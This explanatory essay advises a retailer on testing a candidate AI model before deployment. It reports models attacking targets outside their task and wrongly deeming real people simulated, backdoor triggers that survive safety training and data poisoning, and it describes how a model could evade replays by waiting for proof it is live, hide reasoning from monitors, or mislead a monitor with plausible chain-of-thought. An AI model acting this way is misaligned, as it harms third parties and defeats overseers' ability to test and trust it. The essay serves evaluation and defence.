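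A model may be careless in a test because it believes nothing there is real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's card for the model, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, these results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

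AISI examined a similar question with Anthropic's Mythos 5, after agents running on the model attempted an unauthorised attack during a test in August 2026. Researchers gave the model a summary of its work and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated but never mistook simulated targets for real ones, a pattern AISI calls motivated reasoning.

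If AISI is right, a model can use a suspicion of being tested to justify an action it would have taken anyway. The retailer should therefore count a violation in a test even if the candidate wrote beforehand that the shop was fake, because it may wrongly conclude the same about a real shop.

OpenAI tries to distinguish idle remarks about tests from "oversight gaming", where a model acts on its reasoning about graders or monitors in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A second model makes this judgement by interpreting the chain of thought, which can't establish what caused the behaviour. Removing the clue that prompted the reasoning and running the task again gives better evidence of the cause.

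### Triggers that survive safety training

The best-known experiment on triggers is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. The triggered behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

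Because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, the experiment showed that safety training could fail to remove a trigger, but not that ordinary training produces one. The models are also old now, and later work has added evidence on both sides.

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a classifier that reads a model's activations. Researchers built it using only the difference in activations between a "yes" and a "no" to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It almost perfectly identified the prompts on which models with planted flaws were about to misbehave. A flaw that arose by accident might not leave such a clear signal.

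In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues used a more realistic trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ends. Further training on examples of good behaviour removed these backdoors more easily than ones with simple triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. However, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple trigger in models of very different sizes. A developer could overlook 250 documents among the billions it collects from the internet.

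Dates are an easy trigger for the retailer to test. It can replay 10,000 messages with the date in the prompt set to next month, next year and the first day after promotion, and compare the violation rates. It should also change the dates in search results and order records to match, since a model can infer the date from those. No such search can cover every possible trigger, because a trigger could be any phrase or combination of circumstances. For example, a shared memory file set off the planted fault that Anthropic's audit missed.

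### What a pass is worth as evidence

How much a passed test should reassure the retailer depends on how often a bad model would have passed it. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 1% chance that the candidate hides serious misbehaviour, and that a sound model passes the test 99% of the time. If bad models pass 20% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate which has passed is bad:

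0.01 × 0.20 / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.2%.

The pass has made the danger about five times less likely. But if bad models recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, the result is

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.96%,

so the pass has taught the retailer almost nothing. Recognition also weakens the evidence from a failure:

| Share of bad models that pass | Probability of a bad model after a pass | Probability after a failure |
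|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 45% |
| 95% | 0.96% | 4.8% |
| 99%, the same as sound models | 1% | 1% |

Repeating a test helps only if the results are independent. If every bad model has a separate 20% chance of passing each time, two passes lower the probability that the model is bad to about 0.04%. But the 20% could mean that one bad model in five detects this kind of test and always passes it, while the others always fail. In that case, the probability stays at about 0.2% after the first pass, however many times the test is repeated. The retailer learns more if the second test is of a different kind, such as a replay after a set of written questions.

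The share of bad models that pass is the most important number in this calculation and the hardest to know. It can be estimated by building bad models and testing them. Anthropic's audits caught three of the four misaligned models it had trained for such exercises. That gives an estimated pass rate of 25%, but with so few cases the plausible range is about 1% to 81%. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by themselves. The retailer can run a simpler test by adding a harmful instruction to the candidate's prompt, such as to promise refunds only to customers who mention a lawyer. If the staging process doesn't catch that, a clean result for the real candidate is weak evidence that it will behave well.

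### How far realism can go

The argument for relying on realism is that a model can't respond to a difference its input doesn't contain, so the more closely a stage resembles deployment, the fewer differences the model can use. Measurements from GPT-5.2 suggest that replay can come close to deployment for chat. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were also fairly accurate for many behaviours, and better software would probably have prevented most of their largest errors. Realism also helps against innocent causes of changed behaviour, which are much more common than deception.

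The argument against relying on a replay is that a capable model needs to distinguish it from live use only occasionally. The model could behave well by default and misbehave only when it found clear proof that it was live. Suppose such proof appears in 1 of every 10,000 live messages and never in a replay. A replay would then reveal no violations, whether it contained 300,000 messages or 300 million. At 48,000 live messages a day, the promoted model could misbehave about five times a day. The usual upper bound on the violation rate, 3/*N* after *N* messages without a violation, doesn't apply because it assumes that the test messages come from the same source as the live ones.

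A model could find proof that it is in real use rather than a simulation. For example, a payment service might sign its replies with a secret key. A simulator without the key couldn't produce a valid signature, and an agent with the right tools could check it. A news report from after the promotion date would also be proof. The Mythos Preview card from Anthropic includes a test of a related ability, intentionally taking an action very rarely, which would let a model misbehave without relying on any such clue.

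Realism still makes this strategy harder. If the same clue turns up in 1 of 100,000 replayed messages, a replay of 300,000 has a 95% chance of including it, and the misbehaviour may then show. A model would need a clue that almost never appears in the stage, and would have to judge it correctly every time without leaving traces in its reasoning. Current models get confused about what is simulated, which suggests that they cannot do this reliably. The top severity level in OpenAI's monitor is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and by September 2026 only false alarms and artificial tests had triggered that level. This is moderately reassuring, although the monitor relies partly on models writing down their plans.

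The case for realism is stronger than the objection for ordinary faults in current models. A wrong refund promise doesn't depend on a secret signature, so a good replay will find it. But the objection holds for rare and severe actions by a model that can choose when to act, and replaying more messages doesn't answer it.

### Reading and suppressing internal signs of a test

If a model might hide its suspicion that it is being tested, researchers can look for that suspicion in the activations. A common approach is to run the model on many texts that resemble tests and many that don't, and find the direction in which the activations differ on average. Researchers then score a new text for suspicion by how far it moves the activations in that direction. However, the direction may represent something related, such as exam questions or fiction. A suspicious model could also score low if it represents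 its suspicion in a way that the training examples didn't capture.

A score can show that a model suspects it is being tested, but not whether that suspicion affects its behaviour. To find out, researchers can suppress the suspicion and see what changes. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, both in its 24-hour review and in later analysis, by inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. If misbehaviour rises as a result, the model's earlier good behaviour may have depended on its suspicion that it was being tested.

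Altering a model's activations can also damage the model, so the experiment needs a control in which researchers shift the activations equally far in a random direction. Suppose the candidate breaks a constraint in 10 of 1,000 runs normally and in 30 when researchers suppress the suspicion. If the random shift gives 28, the increase probably comes from damage. If it gives 11, the suspicion was probably restraining the model. Finding no increase when the suspicion is suppressed is weaker evidence that it had no effect, because the suppression may have been incomplete.

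Unlike realism, suppression doesn't require anyone to guess which clue the model noticed, because it acts on the suspicion itself. But it wouldn't stop a trigger that doesn't depend on the model suspecting a test, and it requires access to the model's weights. A retailer that rents its model can only ask whether the supplier has used suppression, and prefer suppliers that publish the rates with and without it, along with a control.

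### Watching the model after promotion

Monitoring in real use observes the model in deployment, so it doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for deployment. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. A monitor that acts before a tool call runs can also prevent the harm. The primer adds that many of these techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

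Monitoring may also be getting harder. Drawing on AISI's tests of frontier models before release, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, which makes the decline more serious.

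OpenAI's own measurements support this. In one test, a model has to control the form of its chain of thought, for instance by avoiding certain words. Among chains of similar length, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, while GPT-6 Astra managed it in 60.9%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might be able to shape it for a monitor. GPT-6 Astra can also do more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves the monitor with only its actions to check.

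Reasoning that looks honest can still mislead a monitor. In one of AISI's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame also notes that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation. A plausible justification in the chain of thought may have persuaded the monitor. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

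The retailer should therefore have one grader judge the candidate's actions alone and another judge them alongside its reasoning, and investigate if either flags a problem. At least one grader should come from a different supplier. The retailer can also check refund calls, address lookups and outgoing emails against its policy without a model, because ordinary software records them and the candidate can't reword those records. It should keep its limits on the size and number of refunds after promotion, because they hold even if the candidate detects that it is live and the graders miss what it does.
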